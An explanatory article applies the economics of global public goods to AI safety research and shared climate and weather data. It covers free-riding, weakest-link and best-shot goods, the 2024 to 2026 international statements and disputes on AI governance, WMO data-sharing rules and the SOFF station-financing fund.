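# Shared Datasets and Joint AI Safety Research as Global Public Goods

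## What is a global public good, and why is too little of it supplied?

A global public good benefits people in many countries, is not used up when one person uses it, and is hard to keep others from using. The usual example is a stable climate, and another is the eradication of smallpox. Governments and scientists now also apply the term to shared datasets, chiefly on climate and health, and to research on making advanced AI systems safe. The term comes from economics, which predicts that countries acting separately will supply less of such a good than all of them would like.

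A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Models lose this label when newer ones overtake them.

AI safety research is technical work, including testing, to find, measure and prevent harm from AI systems. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) covers harms that include accidents and misuse and range from biased decisions and privacy violations to longer-term risks to human agency.

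AI models need large datasets because they learn from examples, not from rules written by hand. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. With too few examples, the model fits chance details of those examples instead of the general pattern. A dataset contains enough rare cases, such as an unusual tumour or a once-a-century flood, only when many hospitals or countries pool their records.

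### Rivalry and excludability

Economists sort goods into four kinds by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else, as with a grain of rice. It is excludable if an owner can keep others from using it, by law, secrecy or technical means. Streetlight is non-excludable because a householder who pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from walking home by it. Paul Samuelson put forward rivalry in 1954 and Richard Musgrave added excludability in 1959, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*.

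| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a cluster of AI chips | Club good: a patient database |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: fish in the open sea | Public good: an open weather dataset, a published safety method |

When one laboratory uses a cluster of AI chips for an hour, no other laboratory can use that hour, and the owner decides who gets it. A thousand research teams can analyse the same patient database without using it up, but the hospital controls who has access. Anyone can download an open weather dataset and pass it on, and any developer can apply a published safety method. Neither data nor methods fit well in the fourth cell, which is for goods that are open to everyone but can be overused. The closest example is a free download server, which slows down for everyone when too many people use it at once.

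A single project can involve goods from more than one category in the table. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety research uses computing power, money and specialised talent, which are rival and excludable, and often produces knowledge that is neither.

There is less agreement on how far a good's benefits must spread for it to count as global. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues (2003), in *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, give a strict definition, under which the benefits extend to all countries, people and generations. They also mention a looser one, under which the good benefits more than one group of countries and discriminates against no population or generation. Few goods meet the strict definition. Anomaly (2009), in a *Book Review* of the economist Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*, names clean air and disease eradication among the purest cases and calls pure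 cases rare. Anomaly also objects to Barrett's counting the protection of human rights as a global public good, because an outcome can be morally desirable without people everywhere desiring it. The economic argument below depends on people wanting the good, so showing that the good is worthy is not enough.

### Why countries leave the bill to others

Suppose a dataset costs $12 million to build and is worth $3 million to each of ten countries. Together they value it at $30 million, so building it would leave the group $18 million better off. But a country that paid for it alone would spend $12 million to get $3 million in value, so none will build it alone.

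Splitting the bill equally would cost each country 1.2 and leave it 1.8 ahead, but a country that stays out while the other nine pay keeps the whole 3. Benefiting from a good while leaving others to pay for it is called free-riding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, a party can reason that its payment will not make an inadequate supply adequate, and that if the supply is already adequate, it can have the good without paying. When all ten countries reason this way, nobody pays, and each gets nothing instead of 1.8.

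The free-rider argument has a gap when countries build something once and then share it. If ten countries agree to fund a dataset under a contract that binds none of them unless all ten sign, a country that refuses gets no dataset instead of a free one, so it does better by signing. Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), considers this case, in which the joint benefit exceeds the cost but no single country's benefit does. He thinks the good will probably be supplied if the countries coordinate. One of his examples is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which was set up under a 1953 treaty.

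The other nine countries can't credibly threaten to abandon the dataset if the tenth refuses to pay, because the tenth knows they would be better off building it anyway. Nine countries sharing a cost of 12 would pay about 1.33 each and still come out about 1.67 ahead. Even five countries would gain by paying 2.4 each for a benefit of 3, while the other five would get the same benefit for nothing. Barrett illustrates the problem with the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that other countries went ahead with after the United States declined to join. The dataset may well get built, but with as few as five of the ten countries paying for it and resenting the terms.

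Most goods are also a matter of more or less, and here the case for undersupply is stronger. The benchmark is Samuelson's condition: supply the good until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost. "Marginal" means belonging to one further unit. For *n* countries:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

To decide whether another bowl of rice is worth producing, we compare its cost with its value to the one person who eats it. Another batch of weather records serves every country at once, so we compare its cost with the sum of its values to all countries. Suppose each batch costs 12 and is worth less than the one before.

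| Batch | Worth to each of ten countries | Worth to all ten | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 30 | 12 |
| Second | 2 | 20 | 12 |
| Third | 1.2 | 12 | 12 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 5 | 12 |

The condition holds at the third batch, where spending the last 12 adds exactly 12 in benefits. A country that counts only the benefits in its own column would not fund even the first batch.

If one of the ten countries has a larger stake, so that the first batch is worth 15 to it, it will pay the 12 and gain 3, and the other nine will free ride. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a common interest does not by itself produce common action, because each member needs its own incentive or must be compelled. He called a group "privileged" if one member has such an incentive, as the large country does here. But that member will not usually buy enough. If the large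 country values every batch at five times what each of the others does, the second is worth 10 to it and the third 6, so it stops after one. Nobody buys the second or third batch, although the ten countries together value them at 28 and 16.8, more than each would cost.

Within a country, the state deals with this problem by taxing everyone, as it does to fund national defence. There is no world government to do the same. The United Nations cannot tax, and countries join treaties only if they choose to, so an agreement must give its members their own reasons to comply. Even a world treasury would have to find out what the good is worth to each country, and a country that expects to be charged according to its answer has good reason to understate that value.

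In experiments, people contribute more to public goods than the theory predicts. In the standard experiment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, ten students might each receive €10 and decide privately how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If all give everything, each leaves with €20. If nine give everything and one gives nothing, that one leaves with €28, so a purely selfish player gives nothing. Contributions typically come to between 40% and 60% of the best possible total. They decline over repeated rounds, though never to zero, and rise when the players can talk face to face. Students are a poor stand-in for finance ministries, which answer to voters and watch their rivals. Still, the results count against the claim that nobody will contribute, and they suggest that regular meetings between governments do some good.

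### Sums, weakest links and best shots

So far, each contribution has added to a total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that contributions can also combine in other ways. The supply of a summation good is the total of all contributions, while the supply of a weakest-link good is the smallest contribution and that of a best-shot good is the largest. If three countries contribute 5, 3 and 1, the supply is 9 for a summation good, 1 for a weakest-link good and 5 for a best-shot good.

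| | Contributions 5, 3, 1 | Smallest contributor adds one: 5, 3, 2 | Largest contributor adds one: 6, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Weakest-link | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Best-shot | 5 | 5 | 6 |

If the smallest contributor gives one more unit, a summation good rises from 9 to 10, a weakest-link good rises from 1 to 2, and a best-shot good doesn't change. The best choice for a rich country therefore depends on the type of good. With a weakest-link good, the country that gives 5 units would gain nothing by adding a sixth, and would do better to pay for a second unit from the poorest country.

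Cuts in greenhouse gases are a summation good, because it makes no difference where they happen. A global rainfall record is roughly one too, since each country's stations add to it. The characteristic weakness of summation goods is that when one country contributes more, others may contribute less. Barrett notes that this happens when the value of further units falls as the total rises.

Disease eradication is the clearest weakest-link good, because a virus that survives in one country can spread to others again. Early warning of epidemics comes close, because the next outbreak may begin in the one place that reports nothing. Chinese authorities kept the outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. Hirshleifer found that undersupply tends to be much milder for goods of this type than for summation goods. As the table shows, a country that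 gives less than the others lowers the supply to its own level, for itself as well as for them, so it cannot free-ride. But a country may be willing to contribute and still lack the means. The smallpox campaign cost about $100 million on top of ordinary disease control and has saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year, a benefit-to-cost ratio that Barrett puts at 459 to 1. It still came close to failing, and some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease without help.

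Best-shot goods are mostly discoveries. Once one laboratory knows how to make a polio vaccine, a second laboratory's half-finished attempt adds nothing. Hirshleifer found that undersupply tends to be worst for these goods, since every country can hope that another will make the effort. AI Impacts (2016), drawing on Barrett's book, is more optimistic. It argues that a good needing only a single best effort will often be supplied, because some country will find the effort worthwhile for itself, and it puts the technical problems of AI safety in this class. Which view is right depends on how the gains are distributed. A best-shot good is supplied when one party gains enough to pay for it alone, but it may not be when the same total gain is spread across many parties. American researchers developed the polio vaccines for Americans, with money from an American charity, and the whole world now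 uses them. Diseases that afflict only poor countries have no comparable funder. By one estimate that Barrett quotes, just 10% of global research funds in 2000 went to the 90% of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the ranking in the laboratory. Their results strongly confirmed it. Participants free-rode least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods.

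### Public by nature and public by choice

No country can keep its share of the ozone layer to itself. The Nautilus Institute's *What are global public goods?* lists the layer among the few goods that are global and public by nature, and treats most other global public goods as products of policy. Data and knowledge are always non-rival, but a password, a patent or secrecy will usually keep people out, so they belong with the goods that policy makes public.

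Kaul and colleagues therefore distinguish goods that could be public from goods that are. A good is potentially public if it is non-rival, non-excludable or both, but it is public in fact only when it is available for everyone to use. In their examples, owners often restrict knowledge through intellectual property rights even though it costs almost nothing to pass on, while most governments make basic education public even though a school could easily turn a child away. Technology can also make a good excludable. Anyone with a receiver could once pick up any radio broadcast, but digital encoding now lets a station shut out those who have not paid. A weather agency that puts its archive behind a login turns a public good into a club good, even though the data are unchanged.

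Sharing existing knowledge as widely as possible gives the largest benefit today, but people who expect to earn nothing from new knowledge may produce less of it. Restricting access can give them a way to earn from it, and it also prevents free-riding. Suppose the builder of the dataset that cost 12 puts it behind a password and charges each country 1.5 for access. If eight countries value it at 3 each and two poorer ones at only 1 each, the eight pay and their fees cover the full cost. The two poorer countries are excluded, although letting them in would cost almost nothing and would be worth 2 to them in total. An open licence would let them in, but it would also give the other eight a reason to stop paying.

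## Who calls shared data and AI safety research global public goods, and who disagrees?

Several groups began calling AI safety, or AI itself, a global public good in 2024. Some apply the term to safety measures, some to scientific knowledge or training data, and China's government applies it to AI as a whole. These things differ in how easily an owner can withhold them and in who would have to act to supply them.

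### Safety measures, knowledge, data or AI itself

The best-known version of this claim comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of computing's Turing Award, took part in the Venice meeting of September 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that losing control of advanced AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, and that the science needed to prevent this does not yet exist. It concludes that, because these risks are global, states must recognise safety as a global public good, and it asks them to cooperate on safety even while competing on AI capabilities.

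The good they have in mind is a set of measures. National authorities would register models, report incidents and agree on emergency plans. Before deploying a model above a set capability level, a developer would have to present a safety case, a quantitative analysis meant to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments, philanthropists and companies would also pay for independent research, including ways to check claims that developers and other states make about their systems. IDAIS wants this funding to grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research and development. It also suggests letting developers into markets only if they meet global standards, which would discourage free riding.

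Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 and helped bring about several arms-control treaties.

Two weeks after the Venice statement, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The only point in the declaration that uses the term is headed "Fostering AI as a global public good" and concerns AI systems that advance health, education and other UN development goals. Blomquist and colleagues interpret the declaration as treating scientific knowledge as the public good, and much of it does concern knowledge, including joint research on safety, open science and a place for researchers from every region.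 Bengio signed both texts, so he endorsed the label for safety and for AI within the same month.

*Governing AI for Humanity*, which the UN's expert advisory body on AI also published in September 2024, calls pooled scientific knowledge a global public good. It proposes that an international panel collect this knowledge, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. Blomquist and colleagues read the report as applying the term to capacity and infrastructure too, since it also proposes a network of training centres, a global fund and a framework for training data. The fund would help pay for computing power, because none of the world's top 100 computing clusters able to train large models is in a developing country. But computing power is rival and excludable, so the case for giving it away has to rest on fairness or on what the recipients would produce for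 everyone.

The advisory body is concerned about missing data as well as data that owners withhold, since large parts of the world have few records of any kind. It proposes data trusts, model agreements for cross-border access, and marketplaces for anonymised data, although a marketplace that charges for access would supply a club good rather than a public good.

The Digital Public Goods Alliance promotes openly licensed software, data and AI systems that serve development goals. Its *Open Data for Public Interest AI* calls for open training data in three areas: languages that current models serve badly, public services, and climate monitoring, mitigation and adaptation. The Alliance complains that developers call a model "open source" when they release only its weights, the numbers that training produces, and withhold the training data. Its version of the public goods claim fits the economic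 definition best, because an openly licensed dataset is non-rival and anyone may use it. Collecting the data still costs money, so the Alliance also wants a reusable toolkit that would make open data cheaper to produce.

China's government applies the term most broadly. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Premier Li Qiang said AI *should become* one when he opened the Shanghai conference that issued the plan. Li's wording is easier to defend, because companies charge for access to many of the best models, and running a model occupies chips that nobody else can use at that moment. Blomquist and colleagues add that the United States moved in January 2025 to restrict transfers of AI technology abroad, which excludes whole countries.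 A model whose weights anyone can download comes much closer to a public good, although its users still need chips to run it.

The Chinese plan also proposes a global data-sharing platform, jointly built datasets, and exchanges of information about safety risks. But it calls for data to flow in a "lawful, orderly and free" way and for only "non-sensitive" technology to flow openly, and each government could decide for itself what counts as sensitive.

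Other bodies use similar language. The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD (2025), asks governments to promote AI as a public good, because most developing countries have a large stake in its future but little influence over it. The 2026 New Delhi summit declaration refers to two voluntary "commons", one for sharing examples of AI use and one for technical resources on trustworthy AI, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*.

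### What would countries actually share?

In March 2025, Blomquist and 15 colleagues, including researchers at Oxford, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment, compared several of these statements. They concluded that no single thing has the role that clean air does in environmental policy. Instead, they describe three layers, each with its own obstacle.

| Layer | Examples | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
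| Technical | Evaluation tools, testing frameworks, safety protocols | Some also help to make models more capable, so rival states may keep them secret |
| Knowledge | Scientific understanding of AI and its risks | A few institutions and regions have most of the expertise |
| Institutional | Good practice in governance, plans for responding to incidents | Putting them into practice takes specialists and agencies that are in short supply |

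A safety protocol can be copied without limit, but applying it requires an engineer who knows how, and that engineer can work in only one place at a time. A country may therefore have free access to everything in the middle column and still get little from it.

Blomquist and colleagues also match safety tasks to the types of supply. They class common standards for assessing AI systems with summation goods, because the standards need contributions from many countries. Basic safety capacity and monitoring are treated as a weakest-link good, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Fundamental advances, for instance in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified), are classed as best-shot goods.

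Standards are a doubtful example of a summation good. Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. If one lax country can attract them, the other countries' stricter standards don't just add up, and the good behaves more like a weakest-link good. A shared collection of incident reports is a clearer example of summation, since every report adds something.

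The weakest link may also differ from the one in disease control, where foreign money could help poor countries eliminate smallpox. In frontier AI, the party that does least for safety may be a rich company or a powerful state that has the means to do more but prefers to spend them on something else, so aid would not persuade it.

Blomquist and colleagues find the public-good label useful because it explains why countries acting separately will do too little, which gives them a reason to coordinate and spend public money. The label also allows for a country whose stake is large enough that it supplies safety for its own benefit, as in Olson's "privileged" group, although they caution that a great power acting alone could intensify a race. Their historical examples favour starting with domestic measures. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant led first to safety improvements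 in the United States and only later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety followed a similar path.

They warn that the label could weaken the accountability of leading developers and states, that safety research overlaps with research that makes AI more capable, and that safety requirements could hold back poorer countries.

### A safety finding and a safe world

A safety finding, such as a test that reveals whether a model is hiding its abilities, becomes a public good once its discoverers publish it. A safe world, in which AI systems do not cause serious harm, is also a public good, since no country could be shut out of it. But publishing findings is not enough to produce a safe world, because developers also have to apply them.

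Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and a published method cuts each developer's chance to 1%.

| Developers applying the method | Chance of at least one serious accident |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Nine of ten | 18% |
| All ten | 10% |

The finding is a best-shot good, meaning that one team's success can supply it to everyone, but the resulting safety depends on every developer using it. Each developer that adopts the method lowers the risk, yet if nine out of ten adopt it, the one that hasn't is more likely to cause an accident than the other nine combined.

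The tenth company may have a good commercial reason not to use the method. Suppose applying it costs the company $5 million and prevents $50 million of expected damage, of which only $2 million would fall on the company itself. Applying it would then produce an expected net benefit of $45 million for the world but leave the company with an expected loss of $3 million. Publishing the method more widely wouldn't change that loss, but making the company liable for the full damage would.

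Shared data also help only when someone uses them. A free flood record can save lives only if a forecaster uses it and a warning reaches the people in danger. But a government that ignores the record mostly harms its own people, so it has reason to use the data if it can afford to, whereas a developer that ignores a safety finding puts people in other countries at risk. Climate data may therefore need only money and training to be useful, while safety findings may need rules too. Data about infectious disease fall in between, since an outbreak that one government ignores can spread to its neighbours.

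The Venice proposals combine the two kinds of good. Research funds would supply findings, while compulsory safety cases and conditions on market access would push developers to apply them. Much of the political disagreement is about these requirements, which a government can oppose while still supporting the funds.

### Does the label spread the blame?

Only a few companies and states can build frontier AI systems, and there is a clear moral case that they should make those systems safe. Blomquist and colleagues fear that calling safety a global public good will obscure this responsibility. If every country is responsible for safety, a company that neglects it can shift the blame to others.

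Calling something a global public good leaves open who should pay for it, though. Clean air is a public good, yet governments make factories pay for their own filters. The scientists at Venice said developers should have to show national authorities that their systems will not cross agreed red lines. Another model is the UN climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share a goal but some are expected to do more towards it.

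Negotiation can weaken such distinctions. Blomquist and colleagues cite an account of the Paris climate agreement talks in which powerful states pushed to reduce the legally binding obligations. The objection therefore applies strongly to declarations that name no responsible party, and much less to proposals that say what a developer must do. It hardly applies to shared datasets, because negligence did not cause most of the gaps in the world's rainfall records in the way that a developer's negligence could cause a dangerous model.

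The opposite worry is that companies may do less safety research if they must give away advances they paid to develop. IDAIS proposes that independent researchers do more of it with pooled money, but this does not help with work that only a developer's own staff can do.

### Justice or market failure?

Nivedita Saksena raised a more basic objection in a 2021 article on COVID-19 vaccines. According to Blomquist and colleagues, Saksena argues that the public-goods framework calls for state action only where private incentives fall short. This, the argument goes, leaves the state helping the market instead of providing goods itself, and shifts attention away from the inequalities that determine who gets access.

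Vaccines show the difference between undersupply and unfair distribution. A vaccine formula is non-rival, and public-goods economics can explain why too few laboratories might look for one. A dose is a private good, because one given in London cannot also be given in Lagos. A country last in line for doses is complaining about unfairness, which the theory of free-riding does not address. Similarly, a clinic may contribute scans to an open dataset and then be unable to afford the diagnostic tool that a company builds from them. The clinic has a grievance even though the dataset is a public good.

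AI safety research can be free for everyone to read, but its agenda can still be unfair if only a few countries choose the questions. The Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* describes a meeting at which many participants, particularly from the Global South, saw safety primarily as addressing existing harms, such as discriminatory systems and misinformation. Some feared that too much emphasis on frontier risks would obscure these harms. The UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN.

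Defenders of the framework can reply that it gives rich countries a selfish reason to help poor ones. If an outbreak or an unsafe AI system anywhere threatens everyone, rich countries benefit from paying to strengthen the weakest link. Kaul and colleagues' looser definition also requires fairness, in that a global public good must not discriminate against any population. But self-interest lasts only as long as the rich country is in danger. It can justify paying for outbreak surveillance in a poor country much more easily than paying for cancer screening there, so people who want both will also need an argument from justice.

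Poorer countries may also resist safety requirements that slow their access to AI, as they resisted emissions limits that could have slowed industrial growth. Some people answer that safe AI will eventually enrich every economy. Blomquist and colleagues reply that a developing country's government can't reasonably give up its share of present gains for a promise of future abundance, especially if it has no say in the rules.

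### The American and Chinese positions

The US government opposed global governance of AI throughout the summer and autumn of 2026. In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged countries to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" and to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). A White House official said Washington would press the G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The G20's leaders were due to meet in Miami in December.

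President Trump put the position most bluntly at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) quotes him rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and refusing to stifle something that would be "bigger than the industrial revolution". He added that the United States would lead safely and responsibly, and that the Department of Justice would keep watch. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, then told the UN Security Council that nothing justified pausing AI development or constraining it through new global structures. He said countries should build their own capacity to understand and use the technology, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* (2026).

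A serious argument for this view is that a global regulator's mistake would slow useful technology everywhere at once, and that a country that holds back cannot be sure its rivals will too. Blomquist and colleagues compare this second fear to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is safest for itself and both end up worse off. But the fear is more a reason to distrust unverified promises than a reason to have no agreement. The Venice scientists wanted research on verification so that states could check one another.

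These American objections are to control, and publishing a test method or opening a weather archive doesn't give anyone control over others. A government could share Trump's view of global regulation and still pay for both. It would find it harder to help make the world safe from AI, because that depends on what developers in every country do. Without international rules, safety would depend entirely on national laws and the developers' own choices.

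Some of those developers want more. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, were scheduled to brief the Security Council the day after Trump's speech. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes their request as close to the opposite of the president's position. On the same day as Trump's speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks and said the leading AI countries must share information about emerging dangers.

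*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Trump's stance even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to *Are global controls needed for AI?* (The Irish Times, 2026), and China's 2025 action plan names the UN as the main channel for governing AI. But Roytburg reported that neither China nor the United States supported a call by the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries for binding safety measures on advanced AI.

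## How did weather and climate data come to be shared, and what has AI built on them?

Governments send one another weather readings every hour, even though they cannot agree on how to govern AI. They share the readings through the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency with 193 member countries and territories, whose predecessor dates from 1873. National weather services have their own reasons to take part, since next week's forecast for Paris depends on today's weather over the Atlantic and North America. A country also takes most of its readings for its own forecasts, so sharing them costs little extra. Free-riding has therefore been a smaller problem for weather data than public goods theory would suggest. The main problems have been that some countries cannot afford to take the readings and others wanted to sell them.

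### From a thermometer to an AI forecast

Ground stations record pressure, temperature, humidity, wind and rain. Weather services also launch balloons, usually twice a day, that radio back readings as they rise. Satellites cover the oceans and other places without stations, but they measure radiation, from which computers have to infer temperature and humidity. Each national service sends its readings in a standard format over a World Meteorological Organization (WMO) network, and other members can receive them within minutes.

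These readings leave most of the atmosphere blank. Forecasting centres fill in the rest with a physical model, a program that calculates how air, heat and moisture move. The model's previous forecast supplies a first guess for every place, and the new readings correct it. Suppose the first guess for a town is 20°C, with a typical error of 2 degrees, and the town's thermometer reads 23°C, with a typical error of 1 degree. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate is:

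estimate = forecast + K × (reading − forecast), where K = 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

The result is 22.4°C, with a typical error of about 0.9 degrees, which is smaller than either source's error. A real system corrects many millions of values together, and a reading in one town also changes the estimate for the next valley.

Weather centres keep improving their models, so their archived estimates jump whenever the software changes, and someone looking for a climate trend could mistake such a jump for warming. A reanalysis avoids this by rerunning old observations through a single version of the model. The best-known one, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 23 member states fund. It describes the atmosphere for every hour since 1940 on a grid of about 31 kilometres. ERA5 stays close to instrument records over places like Germany, but depends much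 more on the model's calculations in regions with hardly any stations.

An AI forecasting model learns by predicting past weather in this record. For example, developers might give it the state of the atmosphere at 6 a.m. and noon on a day in 1985 and have it predict the state at 6 p.m. Training adjusts the model to bring such predictions closer to ERA5's values across decades of data. To forecast ten days ahead, the trained model repeats this six-hour step forty times, using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

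Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast model this way on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. In 2023 it outperformed ECMWF's conventional forecast, which weather offices around the world use. "It surprised a lot of people, us included," its developer Rémi Lam said in Insurance Journal's *AI Drives Weather Data Demand Surge for Europe's Top Forecaster* (2025). By 2025 ECMWF was running its own AI model alongside the conventional one.

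A trained AI model still needs new observations because each forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere. That estimate comes from the same stations, satellites and data blending used for conventional forecasts. Closing a station therefore harms AI forecasts immediately and leaves a gap in the record that later models will learn from.

### The dispute over selling data

For decades, weather services exchanged data freely by custom. *International exchange of meteorological data and products* (Saiki, 1995), written from the Japan Meteorological Agency, describes this as a gentlemen's agreement, with no formal accord between states or agencies. In the 1980s, some rich countries began counting commercial earnings towards their weather services' budgets. Services that sold forecasts did not want competitors to get their data free through a neighbouring country, so some began restricting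 what they sent abroad.

By the early 1990s the WMO was "on the verge of an international data war", according to *Origin, Impact and Aftermath of WMO Resolution 40* (Zillman, 2019). Zillman led Australia's delegation and later became the WMO's president. Some members wanted to keep data exchange free, while others favoured selling data or saw no political way to prevent it. A working group proposed several compromises, but none resolved the disagreement. At the WMO's 1995 congress, negotiators worked late into the night for weeks. On 21 June the president put their draft to the full congress. No delegation spoke against it, and the delegates rose to applaud.

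Resolution 40 committed the WMO to "free and unrestricted" exchange of weather data as a fundamental principle and divided the data into two classes. Members had to share "essential" data without conditions, so it remained a public good. They could attach conditions to "additional" data, for instance on commercial resale, so it could become a club good.

The compromise held, though Zillman regrets that nobody added it to the WMO's founding convention. The people who had lived through the 1995 argument were afraid to reopen it.

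In 2021 the WMO replaced the two classes with new ones in its Unified Data Policy. The WMO's summary says members "shall" exchange core data and "should" exchange recommended data. The policy also extends beyond weather to the oceans, ice, rivers, the composition of the air and space weather. The WMO (2021) attributed the change to rising demand and promised equitable access to the improved products that wider exchange would make possible. This is a simple form of benefit-sharing, in which a small country supplies a few readings and gets global forecasts that it could not produce alone.

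### What must each country report?

A duty to share data achieves nothing in a country that has no data, so the WMO's members also agreed on a minimum for each of them to measure and exchange. *Innovating ways to support developing countries* (Repnik, 2026) explains that this minimum, the Global Basic Observing Network (GBON), is mandatory for all members. The rule for ground stations, quoted by the European observation programme EUCOS, requires a spacing of 200 kilometres or less and recommends 100 kilometres. The stations must report every hour and measure pressure, temperature, humidity, wind, precipitation and, where it applies, snow depth. Balloon stations may be up to 500 kilometres apart on land and must launch twice a day.

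This standard is easy for a rich country to meet. With one station per 200-by-200-kilometre square, a country the size of France would need about 14 stations.

But poor countries are far from meeting it. In the least developed countries and small island states, only 9% of the required ground stations and 13% of the balloon stations report to the standard, according to SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026). In 39 countries affected by conflict or weak government, seven ground stations report at all. The Global Climate Observing System (GCOS, 2026) expected 480 monthly reports from 40 climate stations in 17 Pacific countries and territories in the year to March 2026, and received 246, or 51%.

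The WMO cannot fine a member for failing to report, and a fine would leave most of these countries with even less money for stations. They fail to report because they lack the means, a problem that also nearly caused the smallpox campaign to fail.

### Paying countries to report

The WMO and two other UN agencies created the Systematic Observations Financing Facility (SOFF) in 2021 to fill these gaps. SOFF's brochure, *Systematic Observations Financing Facility*, describes basic weather and climate observations as "a global public good". In an online copy of the fund's terms of reference, Stein gives a 2020 estimate that the poorest countries and small islands need more than 2,000 new or repaired stations.

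SOFF pays in three phases. In the first, a more experienced weather service helps the country count its missing stations and draw up a plan. Finland advises Bhutan, for example, and Nigeria advises Niger. SOFF then gives a grant, through a development bank or UN agency, to repair and build stations and train staff. In the last phase, which had not begun by April 2026, it will contribute to running costs if the stations report. This matters because aid projects have often built stations without leaving money for spare parts.

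By April 2026, 61 countries were receiving help with planning, and 23 had received grants totalling $126 million for stations. Results were only starting to appear. Rwanda had gone from one station that met the standard to four. In the Pacific, crews had to clear unexploded munitions from the Second World War before building, and in Mozambique surveyors rejected a site because a 15-metre building shaded it.

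Twelve contributors had pledged $152.5 million to SOFF, which wants another $150 million by 2027 for countries that are ready to build. In February 2025 the fund's steering committee postponed requests from Bangladesh, Cuba and Zambia for lack of money, and it approved them only a year later.

But money is not the only bottleneck. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report of the Administrative Agent* (2026) shows that by the end of 2025, contributors had paid in $133.4 million, the fund had passed $88.7 million to the agencies that carry out the work, and those agencies had spent $42.2 million. The World Food Programme had spent less than 4% of the $9.7 million it had received. Most of the unspent money is reserved for approved projects, so it does not disprove the shortfall, but it suggests that suddenly doubling the funds would not quickly double the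 number of working stations.

SOFF also wants to borrow against its donors' future payments. According to *Pioneering finance instrument aimed to strengthen resilience and early warnings worldwide* (2025), SOFF is seeking $200 million by the end of 2026 for a bond that would bring 30 countries up to the standard. But the financial news service IFR notes that SOFF lacks the long record of firm donor commitments that allowed a similar vaccine fund to borrow billions.

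### What are free data and extra stations worth?

The US Landsat satellites have photographed the Earth's land since 1972, and use of their images rose sharply after the images became free. In the 1980s the US government handed sales to a company, and the price of a single scene rose above $4,000. The US Geological Survey later sold scenes for about $600, and in its best year, 2001, it sold roughly 25,000. It made the archive free in 2008, and in 2009 users downloaded more than a million scenes, over forty times the earlier record.

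Part of that growth came from faster internet connections, and people download free images that they never open. The Geological Survey therefore also asked users what they would be willing to pay. From their answers, it estimated that the images were worth $3.45 billion to users in 2017, including $2.06 billion to US users. Answers to hypothetical questions are a weak measure of value, but even one-hundredth of that estimate would exceed the $15 million brought in by selling 25,000 scenes at $600 each.

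Weather readings allow a more controlled test. Researchers run a forecasting system twice over the same past weeks, once with all observations and once without a particular kind, and compare both sets of forecasts with what happened. When ECMWF ran this test in 2019 without the readings that airliners send automatically, its short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising height were up to 15% worse. A few months later, the pandemic grounded most of the world's aircraft, which cut off many of those readings.

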